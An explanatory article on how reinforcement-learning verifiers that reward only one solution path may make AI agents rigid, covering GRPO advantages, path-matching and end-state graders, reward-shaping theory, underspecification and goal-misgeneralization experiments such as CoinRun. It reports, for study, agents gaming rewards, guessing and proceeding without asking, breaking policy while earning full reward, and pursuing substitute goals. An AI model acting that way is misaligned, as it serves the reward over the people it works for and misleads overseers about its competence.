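# What AI agents learn from training tasks that reward only one solution path

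## How a task comes to reward only one path

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email, then reads the results and decides what to do next. AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring program often uses a narrow definition of a correct attempt. The program may accept only one sequence of actions, one final state or one way of writing the code, even where a competent person would accept several. Some researchers suspect that agents trained on such tasks learn to repeat procedures when they should be judging what a situation needs.

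### Training on scored tasks

An environment is the simulated setting in which an agent acts, including its tools, data, task and scoring program. In one example from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, the environment is a code repository with a failing test suite, and the agent has to fix the bug. In another, it is a copy of Airbnb's website, and the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The scoring program is called the verifier, and the number it returns is the reward. A rollout is one attempt at the task during training, and a trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in that attempt.

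The algorithm learns by comparing rollouts of the same task. In GRPO, a widely used method, rollout $i$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose that two of eight rollouts pass, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training then pushes up the probability of the actions in the passing trajectories and pushes down the probability of the actions in the others. Now suppose that one of the six failures was in fact a correct solution, of a kind that the verifier does not recognise. This is a false negative. It gets −0.58 like the five wrong attempts, and the model becomes less likely to produce it again. That is how a narrow verifier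 could teach a narrow habit; how strong the effect is in practice is a matter for experiment.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good trajectories that developers have collected, so it needs no verifier. Barber and Denain point out that one good trajectory per task is enough for SFT, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. SFT therefore inherently shows the model a fixed path. In reinforcement learning, the agent can in principle try any path, but the verifier limits which ones earn reward.

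### Four kinds of single-path task

The most literal kind uses a path-matching reward, which depends on similarity to a stored reference trajectory. Suppose the task is to find out whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the reference trajectory calls a tool for opening hours. An agent that reads the museum's web page instead may answer correctly, but its actions do not match. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this type. It adds up the overlap with the reference in tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and rescales the total to run from −3 to 3. The museum agent used a different tool with different parameters, so it has no overlap and gets −3, the same score as a nonsensical call. The order of calls within a step does not matter, because the reward pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls in whatever way gives the best score. A more recent reward,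 *MATCH* (2026), pairs each reference call with the most similar call to the same tool, so a call to a different tool also receives no credit.

A second kind of verifier checks for one exact end state. Suppose a customer asks to move a delivery to "early next week" and the stored end state has Monday in the delivery field. If the agent picks Tuesday, the verifier compares the two databases and returns 0. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) graded this way in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, but tried to prevent such failures. They wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that the customer's wishes and the company's policy allowed only one outcome. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguity. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items and, if only one of these requests is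 possible, prefers whichever saves more money. The agent succeeds only if the return is its sole change to the database and its messages contain two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

The agent in that task is otherwise free to look up what it likes, in any order, and to phrase its messages as it likes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that final-state grading generally accepts many trajectories as correct, as long as they lead to the target state. Where the instructions fully determine that state, the verifier need not reject any correct solution. It can reject one when the instructions leave the target state open, or when an agent finds a better outcome than the designers had in mind, as one model did with an airline booking in the benchmark's successor. The verifier can also accept incorrect solutions. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue the return without the customer's explicit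 confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still receive the full reward.

The third kind comes from hidden tests in coding tasks, which decide the reward for a code change and which the agent cannot see. Suppose an agent is asked to write a function that removes duplicate customers from a list. Its function works but fails the tests because they call it by a name that the task description never mentioned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, describes a similar, real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task can ask for a script without giving a file path while the tests assume a particular one. OpenAI found tests that enforce specific implementation details in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

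The fourth kind is easy to overlook because nothing is wrong with any single task. Every task in the collection has exactly one answer, so the agent never scores by stopping or asking. For example, an agent might be told to email a contract to Dana when the address book lists two Danas. The verifier checks whether the right Dana received the contract, so a guess earns 0.5 on average and a question earns 0. In general, if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance $p > 0$ of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting doubt. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training rewards as presupposing "that every problem is solvable".

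The way developers select tasks also contributes to this. If every rollout of a task fails, all of them get the same reward, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one founder avoided tasks with a zero pass rate partly because they might be infeasible. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes the tasks on which giving up would be right.

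There is direct evidence, at least in mathematics, that training only on solvable problems makes models less likely to refuse unanswerable ones. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on solvable competition problems. The trained models refused between 0% and 16% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test set, even though the prompts had explicitly offered "I don't know" as a reply. In some cases, training had cut the refusal rate by more than 80%. Some training sets do include cases where the model should not act. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), for instance, gives full reward for calling no tool when that is the right move.

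### Orders that the world imposes

Some tasks have only one path because one step needs the output of another, not because a designer chose the order. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know the weather at the destination of their next flight. The agent has to look up the flight first to learn the destination. Similarly, *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hotel-booking tool needs a hotel's internal code, which users are unlikely to know and which comes from an earlier search. In such cases, a verifier is correct to require the steps in that order.

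An order of steps is grader-forced when another order would also complete the task and only the verifier rules it out. If the traveller also wants an exchange rate, the agent can fetch it before the flight lookup, between the two steps or after them. A verifier that stores only one of these sequences rejects two correct ones. Four independent lookups have 24 possible orders, and a single reference covers only one.

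*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how common each type is. The team collected 50,011 tool interfaces and had language models label the relation between pairs of tools, with three models voting and a fourth breaking ties. Of 147,503 links, 43,087 were "hard", meaning that one tool needs a value or a change of state from the other. The remaining 104,416, about 71%, were "soft", meaning that the ordering is optional. The models judged from tool descriptions, and nobody checked each label by running the tools, so the exact share should carry little weight. Still, if it is anywhere near right, a reference trajectory that happens to follow a soft ordering will often be stricter than the tools require.

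A reward can be built around the distinction. Kulkarni and colleagues call a reward "trajectory-invariant" if it depends only on things that a program can check from the agent's calls and the tools themselves (valid format, correct use of each tool, successful execution, the right answer) and never on similarity to a reference. The agent then gets the same reward if it reorders independent steps or uses equivalent tools. *Synthesize and Reward* uses a reward that is only partly trajectory-invariant. Its coverage score credits a step if the steps it depends on came earlier, and otherwise ignores order, but it still checks for a stored set of steps and compares argument values with stored ones.

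Company rules are harder to classify. A shop may require its staff to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund, although the refund software would work without this check. It seems best to count such a rule as part of the world if it would also bind the agent outside training, because the verifier is then checking a real constraint. An order of steps is grader-forced if breaking it would affect only the grade.

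Always looking up the flight before the weather is not evidence that an agent is rigid. Even if an agent always fetches the exchange rate last because the reference solution did, the habit does no harm while any order works. It becomes a problem only if the situation changes and the agent keeps to the same order anyway.

### Why designers build such tasks anyway

Cost is one reason to grade with programs. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, and a training run may need thousands of scored attempts, so having a human judge each one would be too expensive. Programs are also consistent. Yao and colleagues say they write tasks slowly and carefully so that grading can be fast, with a simple comparison of databases replacing "subjective and noisy human judgments". *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* automatically checks the structure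 of an agent's function calls, and says this method scales easily to thousands of functions. In *The Training Grounds*, a practitioner's survey of training environments, Lee (2026) recommends using a language model as judge only where no programmatic check exists, because programmatic checks are faster, cheaper and more consistent.

Path-matching is also attractive because it gives dense feedback. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or end state, so an agent that makes ten calls and gets the ninth wrong can score 0, just as it would if all ten were wrong. Comparing the calls with a reference gives partial credit for the other nine. Qian and colleagues give this reason for their reward, as does *MATCH*.

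Designers may also prefer a strict verifier because it leaves fewer openings for reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of quality. Loosening a verifier to accept more correct solutions may also make it accept wrong ones (false positives).

Anthropic's January 2026 guide addresses this trade-off for testing agents rather than training them, but the graders are of the same kinds. It describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but also "brittle to valid variations". A common instinct is to check that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Anthropic found this too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. The guide concludes that it is often better "to grade what the agent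 produced, not the path it took".

The rest of the guide is more permissive than that sentence. It recommends that designers of coding tests often grade the transcript as well as the result, for instance on how the agent calls tools or treats the user. Its sample grader for a refund task requires three tool calls (verify identity, process the refund, send a confirmation) and allows at most ten turns. Anthropic says its coding sample shows the full range of graders for illustration, and that real coding evaluations mostly rely on unit tests plus a rubric for code quality. But the refund sample also makes sense on its merits, because the shop needs to check identity whether or not the agent is being graded, which is different from requiring an agent to read one file before another.

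For the other two kinds of single-path task, the guide recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, and that a set of tasks include cases where a behaviour is wrong as well as cases where it is right, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". Even experienced teams build faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less constrained setup, it scored 95%.

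### Sutskever's two explanations

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that models did very well on hard tests yet made baffling mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model might fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He offered two possible explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". The second was that researchers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and those who want good results on release day "take inspiration from the evals".

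Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said the models are like the first student, but even more so.

More varied training tasks should help a good deal if the fault is in the choice of tasks, but only to a limited extent if reinforcement learning itself narrows a model. Sutskever thought the second explanation, the choice of tasks, applied mainly in combination with a deeper weakness, which is that models generalise poorly. Neither explanation is specifically about single-path tasks, and he offered no experiment for either. The connection to single-path tasks is an inference. Benchmarks tend to have strict automatic graders, so training tasks modelled on benchmarks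 are likely to have them too. Barber and Denain lend this some support, since they describe companies selling the same environments for both training and benchmarking, and also describe coding tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified.

### Four observable signs

Rigidity here means continuing a trained sequence after the situation has changed so that the sequence no longer serves the task. Judgment means choosing whether to follow, change, question or abandon a procedure, based on the purpose of the task and the current situation. Neither is directly observable in a model, but Lv and colleagues designed tests, in a sandbox of map queries and calculations, that translate fairly well into four signs an observer can check. These signs describe only behaviour. To show that the reward caused the behaviour, an experimenter would also have to train the same model with a different reward and compare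 the results.

- Does the agent take a new shortcut? The experimenters add one tool that does the work of a whole chain of calls from training, and count how many calls the agent makes. This is the weakest sign, since the old route still works and is merely slower.
- Does it reorder its steps when dependencies change? In training, tool B needed the output of tool A; now the documentation states the reverse. A fall in accuracy is not quite enough here, because the agent may just be confused. The telling detail is whether its trajectory follows the old order.
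- Does it switch after a failure? A tool returns an error, an empty result or a notice that another tool has replaced it. Lv and colleagues score adaptation as $e^{-(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of repeated invalid attempts, so one attempt gives 1, two give 0.37 and three give 0.14. With real services, which sometimes fail for a moment, a single retry would be reasonable and the formula is a little harsh.
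- Does it stop or ask when the task cannot be done? The experimenters delete a necessary fact from the request, or make an essential tool fail with no substitute.

The last sign needs the most care, because an agent that refused everything would pass. *HERA* (2026) addresses this by pairing each impossible task with a possible version that has the same goal and differs only in a specified change to the environment. It also checks whether another permitted approach could work, and does not treat a model's failure as proof that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) automates more of the process by running several agents on a task, finding the tools that every successful run used, and removing them. This scales well, but the task may still be solvable without those tools.

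Researchers can measure whether an agent asks for missing information more easily than whether it stops. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave five models task descriptions with corrupted requirements and let them ask for what was missing. The agents asked nothing in 1,849 of 2,250 episodes (82.2%). The researchers also examined 62 episodes in a simulated science lab that one of the models, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed with the full description but failed with the corrupted one. In 59 of them, the model went ahead without asking.

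## What theory predicts an agent will learn

A short calculation shows how strongly a narrow verifier can discourage a correct solution that it does not accept, and predicts which actions the agent will come to prefer. Predicting what the agent will do once the situation changes is harder, because different rules can produce the same actions in training.

### Two correct orders, one of them rewarded

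Suppose a task has two steps, looking up a flight (A) and fetching an exchange rate (B), that can correctly be done in either order. In ten rollouts, the model uses A then B four times, uses B then A four times and fails twice. As before, each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. The figures below average the squared deviations over all ten rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does; dividing by nine instead would make the advantages slightly smaller.

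If only the order "A then B" scores, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$. If both orders score, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4.

| Rollouts | Advantage if only A then B scores | Advantage if both orders score |
|---|---|---|
| Four that do A then B | +1.22 | +0.5 |
| Four that do B then A | −0.82 | +0.5 |
| Two that fail | −0.82 | −2.0 |

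Under the narrow verifier, a correct attempt that does B then A gets the same advantage as a failure, −0.82. These correct attempts outnumber the real failures, so they account for about two thirds of the total negative weight (−3.3, against −1.6 for the failures). The narrow verifier also penalizes each real failure less, with an advantage of −0.82 instead of −2.0.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. Four rollouts therefore make the flight lookup more likely, and four others make it less likely. The rewarded attempts consistently differ from the unrewarded correct ones in which call came first, so the model should learn to start with A. Once all ten rollouts do A then B and pass, the rewards no longer differ, so the model learns nothing more from the task under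 GRPO, and nothing in the reward would lead it to do B then A again.

If both orders score, the reward has no preference between them, although training can still lose variety for other reasons.

### Different rules that score equally well

An agent that always does A then B might be following a fixed routine or working out each time which step has to come first. Machine learning researchers call this kind of ambiguity underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. These models may still behave very differently in use.

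They trained the same model several times, changing only small details, usually the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. After confirming that the copies did about equally well on ordinary held-out data, they ran stress tests on inputs altered in ways that matter in practice. If the copies differed much more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, training had not determined how the model would handle the altered inputs.

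One experiment involved training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

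A second case, closer to the question of routines, is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on data from 703,782 patients, and the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of predictive accuracy. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The time of a blood test depends partly on ward routine, so the performance of a model that relied only on the patient's physiology should have changed little. Instead, performance fell and the versions' scores spread further apart. One version was far more sensitive to the changes than another that differed only in its random seed. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary data, so good predictions had not required information about the routine.

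These models all make predictions and none is an agent, so applying the idea to agents is an inference, but it carries over fairly directly. The table compares three policies (an agent's rules for choosing actions) under a verifier that accepts only A then B during training. The last column gives the chance of success after a change that makes A depend on B's output.

| Policy | Training: B needs A's output | Training: either order works, only A then B scores | After the change: A needs B's output |
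|---|---|---|---|
| Always do A then B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Check which step must come first; if neither, do A first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check which step must come first; if neither, choose at random | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first two policies earn identical reward in training and behave differently only when the order reverses. The reward requires one solution path but does not depend on why the agent follows it, so even a million more tasks of the same kind would reward both policies equally.

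The third policy is sensible, but it loses half its reward on tasks where the order is free. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from this kind of conflict, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it predict the labels, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse.

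A grader that forces one order therefore teaches the agent to treat a free choice as settled, which is usually harmless. It does not by itself penalise checking, as the second policy shows. Checking becomes a disadvantage if the developers also penalise extra calls or limit the number of turns, because the fixed routine gets the same result in fewer steps.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information a model needs to perform as desired. They argue that without further assumptions, performance on familiar data cannot show which model will do best on unfamiliar data. One way to supply the missing information is to collect data from several environments that differ in the relevant respect, which for the two tied policies means tasks in which B has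 to come first.

### The same ambiguity about goals

The rule an agent learns may also concern its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. It calls this "goal misgeneralization", a term it takes from Shah and colleagues. In the CoinRun game, for instance, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right.

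The paper's formal definition distinguishes this failure from mere repetition by comparing two explanations of what an agent does in the new environment. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function, or it is a "device" that carries out a policy without optimising anything. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward and the goal-directed explanation fits its behaviour better.

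Suppose a customer-service agent has learned to issue a refund and then send a confirmation, but the refund tool returns an error. A rigid agent might send the confirmation anyway because that is the next step. An agent that has learned the goal "get a confirmation sent" might find a way around whatever blocks the message, even though the customer hasn't received the refund. The second agent has the wrong goal but adapts well in pursuing it, so it would pass some tests for rigidity, such as whether it switches tools after a failure.

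Incompetence in new situations and pursuit of the wrong goal can need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with an internal model of reward. Better predictions would probably make the agent more competent in new situations, but if its model of reward is biased, they could also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

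Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some substitute goal must match the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Without enough variety, they write, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorised action sequences that break when the environment changes. This is the closest the theory comes to directly predicting rigidity, and the cause it gives is a lack of variety rather than a strict verifier. A collection of single-path tasks could still be highly varied, with a different path in each.

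Langosco and colleagues stress that the two conditions do not guarantee that an agent will learn the substitute. Whether it does depends mostly on its inductive biases, the tendencies of the model and the training method to favour some solutions over others. They expect agents to prefer substitutes that are simpler or that provide more frequent feedback. Matching a reference path provides frequent feedback by design, so agents may prefer it as a substitute for completing the task.

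### Which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged

When designers add rewards for intermediate steps, an agent can learn to collect those rewards without ever reaching the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, arriving has a reward of 100, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forwards now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining reward by going in circles and never arriving. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

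Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which additions are safe. The designer assigns each state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to success. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Whatever the potentials are, the best policies with this addition are exactly the best policies without it. If the designer knows nothing further about the environment, this is also the only safe form, apart from rescaling the original reward. Any other addition may make a worse policy come out on top.

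The proof is short for a task with a fixed end and no discounting. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, write it out for language-model agents. Set the potential of the final state $s_H$ to zero and add up the extra rewards over one attempt. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

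The sum depends only on the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The bicycle no longer gains by circling, because it loses on the return what it gained on the way out. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding such rewards produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. The added rewards therefore give the agent a head start without changing its goal.

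A bonus for matching a reference path does not have this form, because the agent keeps the bonus. For example, a task might be solved by calling A and B in either order, with A then B as the reference. If a correct result earns 1 and each call that matches the reference in its position earns another 0.2, A then B earns 1.4 and B then A earns 1. Both orders would earn 1 without the bonus, and any bonus above zero is enough to break such a tie.

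A large enough bonus can make a wrong attempt earn the most reward. Yi and Song prove this with a task that has two possible actions. Submitting the work leads to a good result and earns 1, while checking it leads to a bad result and earns 0. If the designer adds a bonus of more than 1 for checking, the best policy is to check and fail. Giving a bonus only once reduces this problem but does not remove it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still change which trajectories the agent prefers, while bonuses repeated at every step can also favour longer attempts. The reward in *ToolRL* is even further from the safe form because its similarity score replaces a check on the result.

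A designer could safely give partial credit for progress along a reference path by taking the credit back at the end. In the example, doing A then B would earn 0.2 twice and lose 0.4 on finishing, so both orders would again total 1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more general methods that likewise subtract earlier bonuses at later steps, and their guarantees also hold only under certain conditions.

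If GRPO uses only the total reward for each rollout, the temporary credit cancels out of that total and has no effect. The credit can help only if it is applied to individual steps, but GRPO then rescales those step rewards within each group, so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold.

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a step reward with a similar structure. Its agent answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. During training, the method extracts the answer the agent would give just before it uses the tool and the answer it gives afterwards, and scores each as +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The value of the tool call is the second score minus the first, so it is positive if the call turned a wrong answer into a right one and zero if the call changed nothing. The method then rescales these values within each group and switches off this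 part of the reward for calls that did harm, so the 1999 guarantee does not strictly apply. But the reward still depends on whether a call helped, and it does not use a reference path.

Under the shaping theorem, the set of best policies stays the same. On tasks where A always comes first, that set includes both the agent that checks the order and the agent that follows a routine, so the theorem does not solve underspecification. Removing a path-matching bonus restores the full reward for B then A, but it gives the agent no reason to find out which order is needed.

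### Why the flexible policy might win anyway

The theory so far shows only that a rigid policy is compatible with a single-path reward. It does not show that training will produce such a policy, and there are reasons to think it often will not.

Before agent training begins, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of software documentation and many explanations of why one step precedes another. If it already tends to check what a tool needs, a reward that treats checking and not checking equally gives it no reason to stop. D'Amour and colleagues found that earlier training does affect which of several solutions that score equally well a model adopts. They pretrained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had accuracies between 0.960 and 0.965, but they differed widely in how far they relied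 on gender stereotypes about jobs, with correlations to real employment figures ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another. Pretraining can therefore favour either the better or the worse solution.

GRPO originally included a penalty that helps preserve earlier habits. In *DeepSeekMath*, this penalty has a weight of 0.04 and grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations now set the weight to zero. This removes any protection the penalty gave to a habit of checking.

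Varying which step must come first gives a more direct reason for optimism. Suppose that five of ten rollouts check the required order, and the other five do A then B without checking. If the task needs A first, all ten pass, so the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal. If the task needs B first, the five that checked pass and the other five fail, so their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. All of the training signal in favour of checking therefore comes from tasks that need B first, and only when some rollouts check or try B first. If all ten do A then B without checking, they all fail, and GRPO again provides no signal.

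Yi and Song prove a more general version for a related method, which gives stored trajectories more weight the better they did compared with others on the same task. If $\Psi$ measures how much of some habit a trajectory contains and $w$ is the trajectory's weight, the average amount of the habit changes by

$$\Delta\Psi = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, \Psi)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

A habit such as checking therefore becomes more common if it is correlated with success, even though the reward does not depend on it directly. If success is equally likely with or without the habit, the expected change is zero. This result describes the reweighted trajectories, not the finished agent's behaviour, but it does show that a task collection needs situations in which judgment makes success more likely.

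How many such situations are needed depends on what the training optimises. If one task in 100 needs B first, an agent that always does A then B still averages 0.99, and training that only approximately maximises the average could stop there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. Always doing A then B has a regret of 1 on the tasks that need B first, however rare they are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. Current algorithms do not always find that minimum, but in simple grid worlds they were less prone to goal misgeneralization than standard training.

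An agent may also learn more from an order of steps that the environment requires than from one that only the grader requires. An agent that tries to book a hotel without the hotel's internal code gets an error, which may name the missing code, so the agent can see why the order matters. If only the grader requires the order, an agent that makes the calls in a different order finds that both succeed and gets the right answer, but its reward is zero. Nothing it observed during the attempt explains the score, so it can learn the convention but not the reason for it. This suggests that path-matching rewards on tasks with a free order carry more risk than outcome rewards on tasks with real dependencies, though this is an inference and has not been proved.

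D'Amour and colleagues' method also suggests how to test whether the reward merely permits rigidity or actively produces it. Researchers could train several copies of the same agent with different seeds, because testing only one would not distinguish these cases. They would confirm that the copies do equally well on familiar tasks, then reverse the order of the steps. If only some copies adapt, the training did not determine whether the agent would be rigid. If they all fail in the same way, something in the training favours the routine, and repeating the experiment with a verifier that accepts both orders would show whether the reward was responsible.

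## Early experiments with game-playing agents and with people

Researchers found this problem in video games years before they trained language models as agents. A program could reach a high score by repeating moves that had worked before, and researchers could not tell this from the score alone. Later, researchers therefore changed one thing in a game after training, such as the position of a coin or the behaviour of an opponent, and watched what the agent did. Psychologists had already studied a similar effect of reward in students.

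### Memorised moves in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play dozens of games made for the Atari 2600, an early home console. In its original version, every game started in the same state, and the same moves always had the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of moves.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that does this deliberately. It stores everything it has tried in a branching tree, along with the points each branch earned. It then replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. In an earlier test, this crude method had beaten the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games.

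Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to expose such programs. At each time step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the program's new move and repeating the previous one. The chance that ten changes of move in a row all take effect on time is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. A program that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. The table shows average scores towards the end of 50 million frames of play for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns to choose moves from the screen image.

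| Game | Brute, predictable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, predictable game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored more than twice as much as DQN in the predictable version of Space Invaders. When both programs learned afresh under sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 90% in Space Invaders and 96% in Asterix, while DQN's never fell by more than 11%. The experiment shows that DQN can score well without a predictable game, but it does not rule out that a DQN trained on the predictable version would memorise.

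Varying only the starting position would not have exposed the problem. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under that change, because the game is predictable after the start.

### CoinRun levels and the moved coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, cite maze experiments in which sticky actions often failed to stop agents from memorising levels. A network can learn what to do at each spot in a familiar level, which lets it recover from a late move but doesn't help in a new level. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a game that can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right.

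Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, giving each agent the same total amount of practice. They then tested the agents on new levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two neural network designs.

| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
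|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The larger network needed about 4,000 levels before it did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones, while the smaller network still showed a slight gap at 16,000. In a maze game, narrowing the gap to about one percentage point took 64,000 levels, so there is no general threshold. The smaller network did best on its training levels when it had only 100 of them, so choosing between these agents by training score would have meant picking the one that did worst on new levels.

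Langosco and colleagues trained agents on game levels that all had a coin at the far right. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. To test whether the agents were running to the right or to the end wall, they made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more often than a trivial policy that just runs and jumps to the right, which got it in 55.5%. The trained agent usually picked up the coin by accident on its way right. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

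Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to reach cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

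Armstrong and colleagues instead supplied the missing information after training. Their company's method generated two possible goals from unlabelled images of the new levels, and a person chose the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

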